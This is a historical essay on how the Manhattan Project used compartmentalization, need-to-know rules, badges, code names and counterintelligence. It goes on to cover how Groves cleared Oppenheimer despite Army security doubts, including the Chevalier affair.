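# Compartmentalization and Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

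## What was the Manhattan Project trying to keep secret, and from whom?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Army ran it from 1942, with help from British scientists. By the end of the war it had spent about $2.2 billion on production plants, new towns and university research, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a short official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010). Many of its employees learned what they had been working on from radio reports of the bombing of Hiroshima.

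The project deliberately divided its knowledge into parts and gave each person access to only some of them, a practice called compartmentalization.

The basic physics was public. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, and by the end of January 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had told a conference in Washington about it. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If each fission sets off at least one other, the process sustains itself as a chain reaction, which can be controlled to produce heat and power but could cause an explosion if unchecked. Any competent physicist in 1939 could follow the argument that far, whether in Germany, the Soviet Union or the United States. Nobody yet knew how much material a bomb would take, whether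 a factory could produce it, or whether a government would risk a fortune to find out, and the answers to these questions became the secrets.

### Two fuels and two bombs

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, and only 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain the fast chain reaction a bomb needs. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different numbers of neutrons, and enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Since the two isotopes behave identically in chemical reactions, engineers had to separate them by a very small difference in weight. One method sent charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which deflects the lighter ones more. Another pushed a uranium gas repeatedly through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily. Neither method looked practical at first. Gosling notes that in 1940 a single laboratory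 instrument of the magnetic type would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram.

The second route avoided enrichment. In a reactor, which the physicists called a "pile", some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Plutonium splits more readily than uranium-235, and because it is a different element, chemists can separate it from the uranium.

Neither fuel will explode below its critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction in a given shape and surroundings. In a smaller piece, too many neutrons escape through the surface. In July 1941, a British committee codenamed MAUD estimated the critical mass of uranium-235 at ten kilograms. That November, an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton could only narrow it to between two and 100 kilograms. The figure was worth hiding because anyone who had it could work out whether a bomb would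 fit in an aircraft and roughly how large a factory would be needed to make its fuel.

A bomb also has to take its fuel past that point very suddenly. The gun design fires one piece of uranium-235 into another so that together they exceed the critical mass. Reactor-made plutonium starts its chain reaction too early for this design, so a plutonium gun bomb would blow itself apart to little effect. The implosion design therefore surrounds a plutonium core with explosives that squeeze it until it becomes supercritical, meaning that each round of fissions is larger than the last. Less than three months before the first test, Leslie Groves, the Army general in charge, could still only estimate the force of a bomb as between 5,000 and 20,000 tons of TNT (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945).

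### The sites and the people in charge

Production and design took place at three remote sites. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, officially the Clinton Engineer Works, enriched uranium (using magnets at the Y-12 plant and gas at the K-25 plant) and ran a pilot reactor. Hanford in Washington State made plutonium in three large reactors that the chemical company DuPont built and operated. Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. The university laboratories that had started the work also continued working. The Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago ran the first reactor, at half a watt, under the stands of a sports field on 2 December 1942. The Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley developed the magnetic method, and a group at Columbia University worked on the gas method.

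The distance between the project's sites was enough to keep some information separate. An operator watching dials in Tennessee ordinarily had no reason to hear about Hanford or Los Alamos, and could learn little from the dials without knowing about those sites.

President Franklin Roosevelt made the biggest decisions. A Top Policy Group handled broad policy: Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, Army chief of staff George Marshall, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that ran uranium research before the Army did. Conant, the president of Harvard, chaired its uranium committee. Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, took command in September 1942. He oversaw the Manhattan District, the Corps of Engineers organisation that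 let the contracts and built the plants, which Colonel Kenneth Nichols headed from August 1943. Los Alamos, under the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, in practice reported directly to Groves. Compton directed the Chicago laboratory, and Ernest Lawrence directed the Berkeley laboratory.

Few people knew about all of this. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, Groves recalled that Bush kept Roosevelt informed and sometimes talked to the president's adviser Harry Hopkins, and he knew of no other channel. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014) describes Groves as the only person who knew about the entire project, which is probably too strong given Bush's and Conant's positions.

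| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1940 | A committee of the National Research Council persuades most American scientists to withhold papers on fission |
| June 1940 | The new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), under Bush, takes over uranium research |
| June–July 1941 | Roosevelt creates the OSRD; the MAUD committee concludes that a uranium bomb is feasible |
| December 1941 | The United States enters the war |
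| August–September 1942 | The Army establishes the Manhattan District; Groves takes command of the project |
| December 1942 | The Chicago reactor runs; Roosevelt approves full-scale plants |
| Spring 1943 | Oppenheimer arrives at Los Alamos |
| 16 July 1945 | The first test, of an implosion bomb, succeeds in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | American aircraft drop a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki |
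| 12 August 1945 | The government publishes the Smyth Report, its own account of the project |

### Secrecy before the Army

The project's civilians used compartmentalization before Groves did. He pushed it further than anyone else, and people tend to credit him with it or blame him for it.

Scientists made the earliest attempt at secrecy. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, refugee physicists proposed in 1939 that their colleagues stop publishing on uranium fission. American scientists agreed only after war broke out in Europe, and the committee of April 1940 then set up a working system of voluntary censorship.

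Voluntary restraint was the main safeguard for about two months. When the NDRC absorbed the government's uranium committee in June 1940, it expected to work mostly for the Army and Navy, so it modelled its security regulations on theirs. Its subcommittees had to compartmentalize information strictly, classify all sensitive material and obtain a clearance for every employee. Bush also blocked further publication on uranium and barred foreign-born scientists from the committee. The ban applied even to the Hungarian refugee Leo Szilard, who had helped Albert Einstein write the letter that first got Roosevelt interested, and the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, who was leading the work on a reactor. It did not last long, and in 1941 Bush brought Fermi in to head theoretical studies.

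A clearance is an official decision, after a background check, to trust a person with secret information. Compartmentalization further limits access through the "need to know" rule, which allows people only the information their current job requires, whatever their rank or clearance. A chemist who passes the background check can still be denied information about explosives if their work doesn't require it. Groves applied the same rule to members of Congress and the executive branch, whose office alone did not entitle them to access.

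The OSRD took over the uranium work in November 1941 and largely kept the existing rules, adding measures for personnel and plant protection as its contracts multiplied. From 1942 the programme expanded beyond the laboratories, hiring tens of thousands of people and ordering equipment from companies all over the country, and the Army applied compartmentalization to nearly every part of this work. The National Counterintelligence Center gives some examples. The District divided up plant blueprints so that no one person saw much of the whole. Its equipment orders specified that a firm should not manufacture and assemble an item in the same place. As the plants neared start-up, managers received instructions to spread their orders for raw materials over several suppliers.

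This went well beyond what the NDRC had needed in 1940. A chemical supplier knows no secret physics, but a clever reader with his complete order book might work out what the customer was making.

### Who was not to know

*Restricted Data* (2021), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, covers nuclear secrecy in the United States from the war onwards. Wellerstein calls that secrecy a "regime". According to a reviewer in the RJISSF roundtable on the book, he means the ideas, daily practices and institutions that together turn the wish for secrecy into a reality. Secrecy in this sense requires people to decide who knows and who does not.

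The broadest instruction came from Roosevelt, who told Bush in a note of 11 March 1942 to proceed and required "absolute secrecy". *Documents from Restricted Data*, Wellerstein's selection of papers from his research, reproduces the note. Over the following years, officials read this requirement as a mandate to hide even the existence of a secret project. In the same note, Roosevelt told Bush to push the work with due regard to time, which he wrote was "very much of the essence", but he did not say what should happen if secrecy and speed conflicted.

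In practice, the District's security officers had a more modest goal. They doubted that they could hide so large a project completely, and concentrated on preventing leaks of any useful knowledge about its scientific ideas, industrial techniques and military purpose.

Germany and Japan were the obvious countries to keep the project secret from. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, the project's leaders hoped secrecy would keep the Axis powers from learning that the Allies were interested in atomic weapons, give Germany in particular less reason to speed up its own research or send spies and saboteurs, and make the bomb a surprise. Germany was the feared competitor. Fission had been discovered in a Berlin laboratory, and the Allies did not learn until 1944 how little progress the Germans had made. Japan had cyclotrons and a small research effort, but shortages kept it from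 becoming a serious rival, so secrecy there mainly served to preserve surprise. Arjun Makhijani draws attention to a line in Groves's April 1945 memorandum to Stimson: "The target is and was always expected to be Japan." Groves wrote this in the last months of the war, and it fits poorly with the fear of Hitler that had prompted the work.

It is less clear whether the secrecy was originally aimed at the Soviet Union, an ally that does not appear among those founding aims. Groves later counted keeping the bomb from the Soviets as one of his goals, but his recollection after the war is weaker evidence than a wartime order. By February 1943, American counterintelligence agents knew that the Soviets were getting information about the Berkeley laboratory. From then on, security officers had to deal with the Soviets, whatever the intentions had been in 1942. Even the British, who were partners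 in the work, found the Americans using compartmentalization as a convenient reason to withhold information, and settling the matter took months of negotiation.

The project's leaders kept it secret from Congress and the American public, who, unlike foreign powers, had a claim to the information. Late in 1942 Bush wrote to Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy", and he recommended a fund for the president to spend at his discretion. Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, gives two reasons. Congress had a reputation for leaking, and Bush also feared, for reasons unrelated to the enemy, that no committee would believe an atomic bomb was anything but science fiction. According to Wellerstein, the leaders reasoned that the project would probably survive if Germany learned of it, but that Congress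 could stop it by cutting funds or starting a public debate.

The project kept a large sum of money secret. Bush's estimate that December was $400 million according to Wellerstein and $500 million according to Gosling, and the final cost was at least four times either figure. Gosling calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves decide quickly and with little regard for ordinary politics. In Wellerstein's account, fear of the Nazis led to secrets being kept from the government's own overseers. Both descriptions seem right, since Groves had that freedom because those overseers were kept uninformed.

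The project also kept secrets from its own staff. The simplest reason was that people cannot reveal, carelessly or deliberately, what they never learned. Groves also thought that people who knew only their own job would get on with it. Bush considered recruiting physicists as a way to keep them quiet, because so many already understood fission that he could not hide the subject from them. In February 1942 he wrote that if a bomb began to look close, it might be well to take in "practically every physicist in the country" with a background in the subject and put them under thorough control. He added that the time for this had not come.

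Keeping information from the project's own staff, unlike keeping it from anyone else, could also delay the bomb. If a chemist at Oak Ridge lacked a fact that somebody in Chicago had, a problem might go unsolved for months. Groves and his scientists spent much of the war arguing over how often that happened.

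## How did the need-to-know rules work day to day?

The rules that Groves and his scientists argued over were written down. Army regulations already made soldiers, civilian employees and contractors responsible for protecting any classified information they handled. The Manhattan District went further and limited how much of it any one person could have. Its regulations, which the National Counterintelligence Center quotes, allowed people only information they needed for their jobs, and only the amount "necessary for him to execute his function". A welder at the gas plant, for example, needed to know how airtight a joint had to be, but not which gas would flow through it or what the plant was for.

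The regulations also told managers to put employees "into small working groups or teams so far as possible". Each team was to work on its own phase of the job, and its members were not free to inspect or discuss another team's work. The two tests controlled only what supervisors told their staff. The rule on teams also kept employees from learning about other teams' work from colleagues in the workshop or at lunch.

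In his postwar memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". His rule, which he described as "not capable of misinterpretation", was to tell a man "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". He wrote that the rule also made people more efficient.

The word "needed" was open to interpretation. A scientist often discovers what he needs by hearing about something he never asked for, and he cannot request a result he doesn't know exists. Someone else has to judge what he needs, and under the same rules that person may not know about the result either. Groves promised each man everything his job required, but the District's regulations were worded more narrowly, restricting an employee to "the minimum necessary for the proper performance of his duties". A cautious security officer and an impatient physicist could both claim to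 be following the policy.

Groves's view of the project helps explain why the rule looked so simple to him. Goldberg points out in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many components the project depended on. Most of the others were things like pumps, cables and concrete, and a firm making pumps can usually get everything it needs from a specification. A specification for research is much harder to write, because nobody yet knows what the answer will depend on.

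### Drawings, contracts, code names and badges

Much of the day-to-day work of compartmentalization was handling paper and equipment. Dividing the blueprints limited what the foreman on the building site could learn, assembling equipment separately did the same for the manufacturer, and splitting orders for raw materials did so for the chemical supplier.

The District negotiated thousands of contracts, and its security staff advised on how secret each one should be. Inspectors from headquarters then visited the contractors to see how they stored and handled documents. They also checked how firms recruited staff, what they wrote in letters, and what they filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission when they registered stock, since those filings had to describe the company's business. The District also reviewed its own correspondence with the Selective Service, which ran the military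 draft, because a letter asking it not to draft a particular physicist could reveal a strong demand for physicists. When a contract ended, the firm had to return its classified material or show that it could protect it.

In May 1944 the District set up a separate section for "Safeguarding Military Information", the Army's term for this kind of work. Its staff decided how documents could refer to equipment, materials and processes, and assigned code names where none existed. Los Alamos became Site Y, the implosion bomb became Fat Man, and Arthur Compton became A. H. Comas. Plutonium became 94, its atomic number, which a physicist would soon have recognized. Code names like these gave little protection against an expert with a stack of documents, but more against someone who overheard a telephone call or picked up a single letter.

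Guards could tell from the colour of a person's badge whether to let them through a door, without knowing any of the secrets themselves. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, each badge carried the employee's photograph, job and level of clearance. Construction workers, junior engineers and metallurgical workers generally wore red or blue badges and learned only what their tasks required. Leading scientists and engineers wore white badges and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. At Los Alamos, a white badge also admitted its wearer to lectures on the laboratory's progress. The museum describes these grades as clearances, but they usually followed from a person's job, so in practice the colour showed what the wearer needed to know.

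Security officers also needed the staff to cooperate, so they issued a manual and later a bulletin, showed training films, put slips in pay packets and stuck reminders on telephones. Persuading people was awkward because the rules stopped officers from telling most workers what the secret was or why it mattered. At one plant, officials gave a false explanation instead.

Groves commissioned a classified history of the project in late 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History* page. It ran to thirty-six volumes and existed in only a handful of copies. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes the statement in Volume 14, on intelligence and security, that the grounds for protecting information were "largely patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men", along with the argument that less publicity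 would make the enemy's job harder and preserve surprise.

Punishment was usually mild. When investigators traced a leak to an employee, they normally reprimanded him, told him the Espionage Act might apply and warned him not to do it again. Volume 14 is the security organisation's account of itself, so it is better evidence of what security officers did than of how effective they were.

### What Chicago and Los Alamos could tell each other

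Badges and small teams controlled information inside a site. For exchanges between sites, military administrators preferred written agreements that specified what people could share and how. The National Counterintelligence Center considers the agreement between the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and Los Alamos one of the most important. The two laboratories depended on each other because Chicago was designing the process for making plutonium and Los Alamos had to turn it into a weapon.

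Groves met Compton and Oppenheimer in June 1943 to settle the principles for exchanging information between the laboratories. They agreed to exchange only data that would "benefit work at both Chicago and Los Alamos". The agreement detailed what people could and could not share, and it barred exchanges about production piles, military weapons and the time schedules of various developments. It also named the individuals at each laboratory who could exchange information, which they could do through formal reports, secret correspondence, or visits and conferences.

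For the most sensitive subjects, and wherever there was serious doubt about whether to share something, Oppenheimer or a specifically designated group leader had to travel to Chicago. If a matter fell outside the agreement, project leaders could ask the district engineer or Groves for special permission.

If a Chicago chemist found a better way to purify plutonium and thought Los Alamos might want it, he first had to consider whether the result helped both laboratories and whether it touched on a forbidden subject, such as the production piles. If it passed and he was not on the list, he had to give it to a colleague who was. The colleague could then put it in a report or a secret letter. If the colleague had serious doubts about whether the agreement allowed this, the result had to wait until Oppenheimer or the group leader visited. A question that the agreement did not cover went up to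 the district engineer or Groves, neither of whom was a chemist.

The test of mutual benefit was stricter than need to know. The District's regulations required only that the recipient need the information. As worded, the agreement also required a benefit to the laboratory that supplied it, so a result from Chicago that helped only Los Alamos would have failed the test. Probably no one applied the test that literally every time, but a security officer who wanted to refuse a request could cite the wording.

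The arrangements for sensitive matters also favoured Los Alamos. Its people travelled to Chicago, but the agreement gave Chicago's scientists no right to take their questions to New Mexico. Oppenheimer could therefore learn a good deal about Chicago's work while keeping weapon design at his own laboratory. This made sense if the aim was to limit bomb design to as few people as possible, but it meant Chicago's staff had to guess what the weapon designers would find useful.

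The laboratories were not allowed to share schedules with each other, but Los Alamos had to know when its plutonium would arrive. It got its dates from above, and Groves could compare all the laboratories' timetables. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (Part 12, recorded in 1965), Groves recalled that Oppenheimer worked to a schedule given to him. Los Alamos had to be ready to test as soon as it received the plutonium, and to ship the gun bomb as soon as it could shape the uranium from Oak Ridge.

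The three men wrote that the main objective of the agreement was "to maintain as rapid and effective interchange of information as possible". That same month, Richard Tolman, a physicist who advised Groves, thought the proposed rules "perhaps not quite as liberal as may later prove warranted". Within weeks, Oppenheimer and Edward Teller, a physicist then working part-time at Los Alamos, were worried that the laboratory had too few channels to the other sites. Tolman worked for Groves and Oppenheimer had helped negotiate the agreement, so these complaints did not come from opponents of secrecy in general.

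### Lansdale, Calvert and Parsons

The organisation that enforced these rules began before the Army took over the project. In February 1942 Conant asked Army intelligence for help because leading scientists on the project feared that security was lax, particularly at Berkeley. The Army sent him Captain John Lansdale, a lawyer from Cleveland. Lansdale's draft memoir, *Military Service* (1987), describes how he went to California in civilian clothes, pretending to be a lawyer who wanted to do some research before he joined up. A professor he met on the train gave him a letter of introduction to the university's law school.

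On 20 February, Lansdale walked up to the building site of Berkeley's new cyclotron, a machine that uses a huge magnet to accelerate particles. He passed through two open gates with signs forbidding visitors. In about two hours there, he saw blueprints lying on a bench and talked at length with the construction superintendent, who told him that the job was far behind schedule. Groves later said in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that he had inherited "great carelessness" in security. He had some reason to criticize his predecessors, but the diary Lansdale kept during the visit supports the claim.

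Colonel James Marshall, who became the first district engineer in June 1942, set up a small section to protect personnel, plants and documents. Finding spies remained the job of Army intelligence, where General George Strong put Lansdale in charge of that work for the atomic project. The Army had divided the United States into regional commands with their own intelligence staffs. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Lansdale visited each command and asked it to choose an officer who would report directly to him, bypassing both the local intelligence chief and the commanding general. The need-to-know rule thus shut out even generals whose own officers were working for Lansdale. His own group worked in the Pentagon under the cover name Investigation Review Branch, and in practice it answered to Groves.

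In February 1943 Strong transferred Captain Horace Calvert to the District's headquarters to run a new Intelligence Section. That July, just before the headquarters moved from New York to Oak Ridge, the District merged the section with Marshall's protective section under Calvert. The District also built up its own detachment of the Counter Intelligence Corps (CIC), the Army's security investigators, and eventually had eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena. A branch officer usually worked out of the local area engineer's office and served as the engineer's security officer, but took orders from the District's security chief.

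A War Department reorganisation then threatened to break up this arrangement. To save effort at home and concentrate on counterintelligence overseas, the department decided to move its domestic work to another office from 1 January 1944 and leave more of it to the regional commands. The commands would also have kept the files on individuals, which the project's officers considered essential. Lansdale asked for an exemption and did not get one, so Groves moved Lansdale's whole unit into the Manhattan District.

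Lansdale became Groves's special assistant for security in Washington. Calvert left for an intelligence mission in London, and Lieutenant Colonel William Parsons took over at Oak Ridge. In February 1944 the security section became a full division inside the district engineer's own office. Parsons brought in 25 officers and 137 enlisted men from the Army, and the District recruited many civilians. One branch collected written reports from field teams across the country, which Groves used when briefing his superiors. The lines of command were still untidy after this centralisation. Parsons officially reported to Nichols but also kept Groves informed directly, and in a 1965 interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves admitted there was friction when Lansdale bypassed Parsons.

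The division did much of its work undercover. When suspected espionage cases seemed to increase in 1943, Groves chose some of the District's CIC agents to work undercover in project offices, laboratories and plants. They set up listening posts and searched personnel records. Outside the fence, surveillance squads followed suspects with telephoto lenses and hidden recording devices. *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of Volume 14 that the government released later than the rest. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years. Another became a hotel porter and was promoted to bell captain within a few months. Others posed as electricians, exterminators and gamblers.

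The CIC also supplied bodyguards, who accompanied Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and Fermi almost continuously. Marshall suggested that the guards double as drivers to hide their role and make accidents less likely. Compton's guard was a former Chicago policeman who travelled as his "special assistant" and joined the local police force when Compton lived at Oak Ridge.

Guards who protected a scientist could easily watch him too. Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer investigating Oppenheimer, recommended in June 1943 that Oppenheimer's guards also keep a check on him. The team protecting Niels Bohr, who travelled under the name Nicholas Baker, also reported on him. In one report that Wellerstein found in the archives, an agent described Bohr and his son as "extremely absent-minded" and said that only quick work by one of the team had stopped a car from hitting them at a crossing.

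### Who could see the whole

Someone still had to combine the separate pieces of work, and the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge show how much depended on this. By 1945 the site had added thermal diffusion to its gas plant and magnets. Groves explained in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History interview that each method could feed the others. Thermal diffusion raised the share of uranium-235 slightly, the gas plant raised it further, and the second of the magnets' two stages, called Beta, produced the final material. The best route through the plants changed every time engineers switched on new equipment.

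Lawrence offered to calculate the routes, but Nichols took over the job with his own group, and Groves, who called it "strictly a military operation", checked the results. The job also involved a choice about the timing of the bombs. Pushing extra material through the plants at the last moment could bring the first bomb forward by perhaps two days, but would delay the second by about a week. The manager of one plant could not have made that choice, or even known about it, because it required knowing the output of every plant, the amount Los Alamos needed and the plan for using the bombs.

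A few people besides Groves knew this much. A Military Policy Committee of Bush (with Conant as his alternate), General Wilhelm Styer and Admiral William Purnell supervised him. Conant and Tolman also advised him and inspected sites on his behalf. Conant might spend three or four days in one small part of the magnetic plant, and Tolman would sit through meetings at Los Alamos. In December 1942 Compton proposed enlarging the number of "responsible persons who are free of compartmentalization", so the project's leaders already recognised that some people had to be exempt.

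But the people above Groves relied on him for much of what they knew. He wrote the minutes of the Military Policy Committee. He told Voices of the Manhattan Project that the early minutes recorded the committee's decisions, while later ones also listed decisions he had made and was reporting. He said this list grew until the last few sets contained almost no decisions by the committee. In the other interview, he disputed Margaret Gowing's history *Britain and Atomic Energy*, in which Bush and Conant made policy and Groves carried it out. He said his part in policy had started at zero and kept rising while theirs fell.

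Groves's military superiors asked him for very little. He remembered taking a report to George Marshall in December 1942, preparing the next one in August 1943, and perhaps two more written reports after that. He wrote the August report only because he suddenly learned that Roosevelt and Churchill were about to meet in Quebec. Nichols delivered it to Marshall, who had it put in a safe because he thought it had come too late. Groves did not think he had dealt with Stimson before the autumn of 1944.

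Groves gave these interviews twenty years later and clearly enjoyed describing his independence. The National Counterintelligence Center mentions periodic briefings to the Military Policy Committee and the Top Policy Group, which suggests somewhat closer contact than he remembered. Bush could also speak to Roosevelt without going through Groves. Still, Groves criticized the arrangement, saying that in Marshall's place he would have required reports, and that nobody in that position should have let him "go freewheeling".

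Compartmentalization tends to make a project's leaders hard to challenge, even if nobody intends it. Someone who knows only one part of a project can criticise that part but cannot judge whether the leaders are choosing well between the parts. Exceptions require approval from the top, so the leaders learn from each request what a site is missing and decide whether to supply it. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, even travel between Manhattan Project sites required Groves's permission. Anyone who wanted to challenge him on the project as a whole would have needed information that he controlled.

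Groves left many decisions to other people. He said that everyone had "a free hand", and when the gas plant was in trouble, he let Nichols start, without asking him, any promising work that cost less than five million dollars. Percival Keith, the engineer responsible for that plant, took the job on condition that he had complete authority over decisions on the spot. Groves agreed, but later explained that Keith had this authority only "if I wasn't there".

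Concentrating so much knowledge in Groves also put the project at risk if anything happened to him. He had no designated successor until about January 1945, when Stimson made him take General Thomas Farrell as his deputy. Groves thought Stimson should have insisted much earlier. Even then, Farrell had to agree that if he took over, he would defer to Nichols on everything until he knew better.

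## How were people vetted, and why was Oppenheimer cleared?

The Manhattan District had to decide whether to admit each person before the need-to-know rule could apply to them. The civilian agencies had already required a clearance for every employee on the uranium work, but in 1940 these were a fairly small number of people, mostly at universities. The District had to clear physicists, typists, machine operators and construction crews by the thousand, and it was always short of trained scientists and technicians.

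The Manhattan Project checked people in two stages. New employees first went through a routine clearance, which could find only what was already on record, such as an arrest or Communist Party membership. CIC agents then investigated some of them more thoroughly. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, they did this mainly when the routine check suggested that an employee might be a security risk or produced too little information to judge him. Scientists and technicians who had recently come from abroad were typical cases, especially those from countries under Axis control, where investigators could not ask the local police about them.

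An investigation could also start long after someone had begun work, as it did with Szilard. The District's surveillance squads handled many of these later inquiries, and a special board at Oak Ridge reviewed security cases. Apart from those about mishandled information, most of the CIC's cases began with an allegation that an employee was disloyal or belonged to an organisation with subversive aims. The District's history, which FAS quotes, records more than 1,000 "general subversive investigations".

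Because trained scientists were scarce, the project's leaders decided early on to weigh the risk that someone posed against what he could contribute to the bomb, so a bad report did not automatically rule him out. Groves later explained that every security decision, including clearances, had to serve the completion of the weapon: "Speed of accomplishment was paramount." Bush had made a similar choice in 1941, when he relaxed his ban on foreign-born scientists to bring in Fermi.

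Under this policy, two people with identical files could receive different decisions if one of them was easier to replace. The policy also required someone to estimate each person's contribution, and a security officer had no good way to judge how much a theoretical physicist was worth to the design of a bomb. Groves made that judgement himself for Oppenheimer, the hardest case of the war.

### The file on Oppenheimer

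When Groves appointed Oppenheimer to run Los Alamos, he knew that Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance from the OSRD. Oppenheimer had worked on the project since late 1941 under Compton, and in the summer of 1942 he took charge of the team studying the bomb itself. This experience was a large part of why Groves thought him the best choice.

Bush, Conant and the other scientific leaders knew in general terms about Oppenheimer's past. During the 1930s he was drawn to several Communist-front organisations, groups that the Communist Party covertly controlled or influenced, and he gave money fairly regularly to causes the party supported. His wife, brother and sister-in-law were former Communists. Some of his friends, including his former fiancée, sympathised with the party. The National Counterintelligence Center states that he was never a member, though some historians dispute this.

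He also seemed to be moving away from the party. He began to have serious doubts about the Communists in 1939, when the Soviet Union signed its pact with Nazi Germany. But he kept contributing to Spanish War Relief through party channels until the spring of 1942, after he had been on the bomb project for months. He also still saw his old friends occasionally.

The question of his clearance came up again in the spring of 1943, just as he was settling in at Los Alamos. Groves had asked Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, who ran counterintelligence for the Army's Western Defense Command, to investigate suspected Soviet espionage at the Berkeley Radiation Laboratory. Several of the men Pash suspected had ties to Oppenheimer, or seemed to, and Pash began to suspect Oppenheimer too. On 29 June he reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party", and he offered three courses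 of action:

1. Replace Oppenheimer as soon as possible.
2. Train a second-in-command at Los Alamos who could take over from him.
3. Call him to Washington, where Groves and General Strong, the head of Army intelligence, would brief him on the Espionage Act, tell him the government knew about his Communist affiliations, and warn him that it would tolerate no leaks.

Pash recommended the third course. He expected Oppenheimer to want "to protect his own future and reputation", and therefore to cooperate with any plan that left him in charge. The same proposal included bodyguards who were to keep a check on Oppenheimer.

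Groves briefly visited Los Alamos, where he presumably discussed the matter with Oppenheimer, and on 15 July he ordered that Oppenheimer be cleared. Back in Washington a few days later, he repeated the order more forcefully. The clearance was to go through "without delay, irrespective of the information which you have", because Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project".

### Why Pash and Groves disagreed

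Pash and Groves disagreed less than the order makes it seem, since Pash's preferred course also left Oppenheimer in charge of the laboratory. They had different reasons for thinking this was safe. Pash doubted Oppenheimer's loyalty but believed his ambition would keep him in line, provided he knew the Army was watching. Groves thought he was loyal, and in 1947 told the Secretary of War that careful study had convinced him Oppenheimer was "fundamentally a loyal American citizen", despite his record.

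Their jobs partly explain the difference. Pash was looking for spies, and he would have been blamed for missing one but not for a delay at Los Alamos. Groves was responsible for the bomb. Removing the director of a laboratory that was only a few months old would have set the work back immediately, while a leak might never happen. He acknowledged this difference in the 1947 letter, writing that Oppenheimer "would not be cleared by any agency whose sole responsibility was military security".

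Groves and Lansdale both had to defend the decision to clear Oppenheimer in 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme after the war, had suspended his clearance the previous December, and it revoked the clearance after a four-week closed hearing. The Secretary of Energy vacated that ruling in December 2022, according to OSTI's *J. Robert Oppenheimer Personnel Hearings Transcripts*, the government's online edition of the record. In the testimony excerpted in Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, Groves was asked whether his security officers had advised against the wartime clearance. He answered that they had reported that they "could not and would not clear him". He also estimated that security problems had taken up about 5 percent of his time in the Army. Lansdale testified that Groves considered Oppenheimer essential, knew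 him well by then and believed he was loyal, and intended to clear him regardless of the reports.

Groves therefore had evidence that Pash lacked. He had worked with Oppenheimer for months, while Pash was judging him largely by his friends and his past. But a capable spy would also have made a good impression on Groves, and Groves had chosen Oppenheimer himself, which gave him a reason to interpret an ambiguous file in Oppenheimer's favour. Groves's fullest defence of Oppenheimer's loyalty dates from after the bombs had worked. In the order of July 1943, he did not mention loyalty and justified the clearance only by how much the project needed Oppenheimer.

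Nobody can now test whether Oppenheimer was indispensable. Pash's second option, training a deputy, would have made him less so by giving Groves an alternative if the suspicions grew stronger. Groves was slow to arrange for a deputy even for himself.

### The Chevalier affair

Oppenheimer gave the security officers a new reason to doubt him when he visited Berkeley in late August 1943. He told Pash he had learned that a member of the university staff, once a close friend, was acting as a go-between for some Radiation Laboratory employees and the Soviets. An official of the Federation of Architects, Engineers, Chemists and Technicians, a union then trying to organise the laboratory's staff, had recruited this friend. In Oppenheimer's account, three people had been approached. He refused to name the friend, saying he was certain the man was no longer passing information.

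In June, Pash had reported on Oppenheimer as a possible Communist. Now Oppenheimer had volunteered a lead on Soviet espionage but withheld the name Pash needed to follow it up.

Groves took over the matter and told Oppenheimer he would order him to answer if necessary. Oppenheimer then named Haakon Chevalier, a professor of Romance languages at Berkeley, but did not correct the story about three people.

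Oppenheimer changed his account after the war, telling the FBI in 1946 that he had made up the earlier version. In his later account, Chevalier had approached only Oppenheimer, who had turned the idea down.

The two versions contradict each other, so Oppenheimer misled either a counterintelligence officer in the middle of an espionage inquiry or the FBI three years later. He admitted to misleading the officer, and if that admission was honest, he had set investigators looking for contacts who did not exist. He may have wanted to warn the Army about the union official while protecting Chevalier, and perhaps also himself, since he had not reported the approach when it happened. Groves kept Oppenheimer in charge of Los Alamos, and testified in 1954 that he put Oppenheimer's reluctance down to a schoolboy's belief that it is wicked to tell on a friend.

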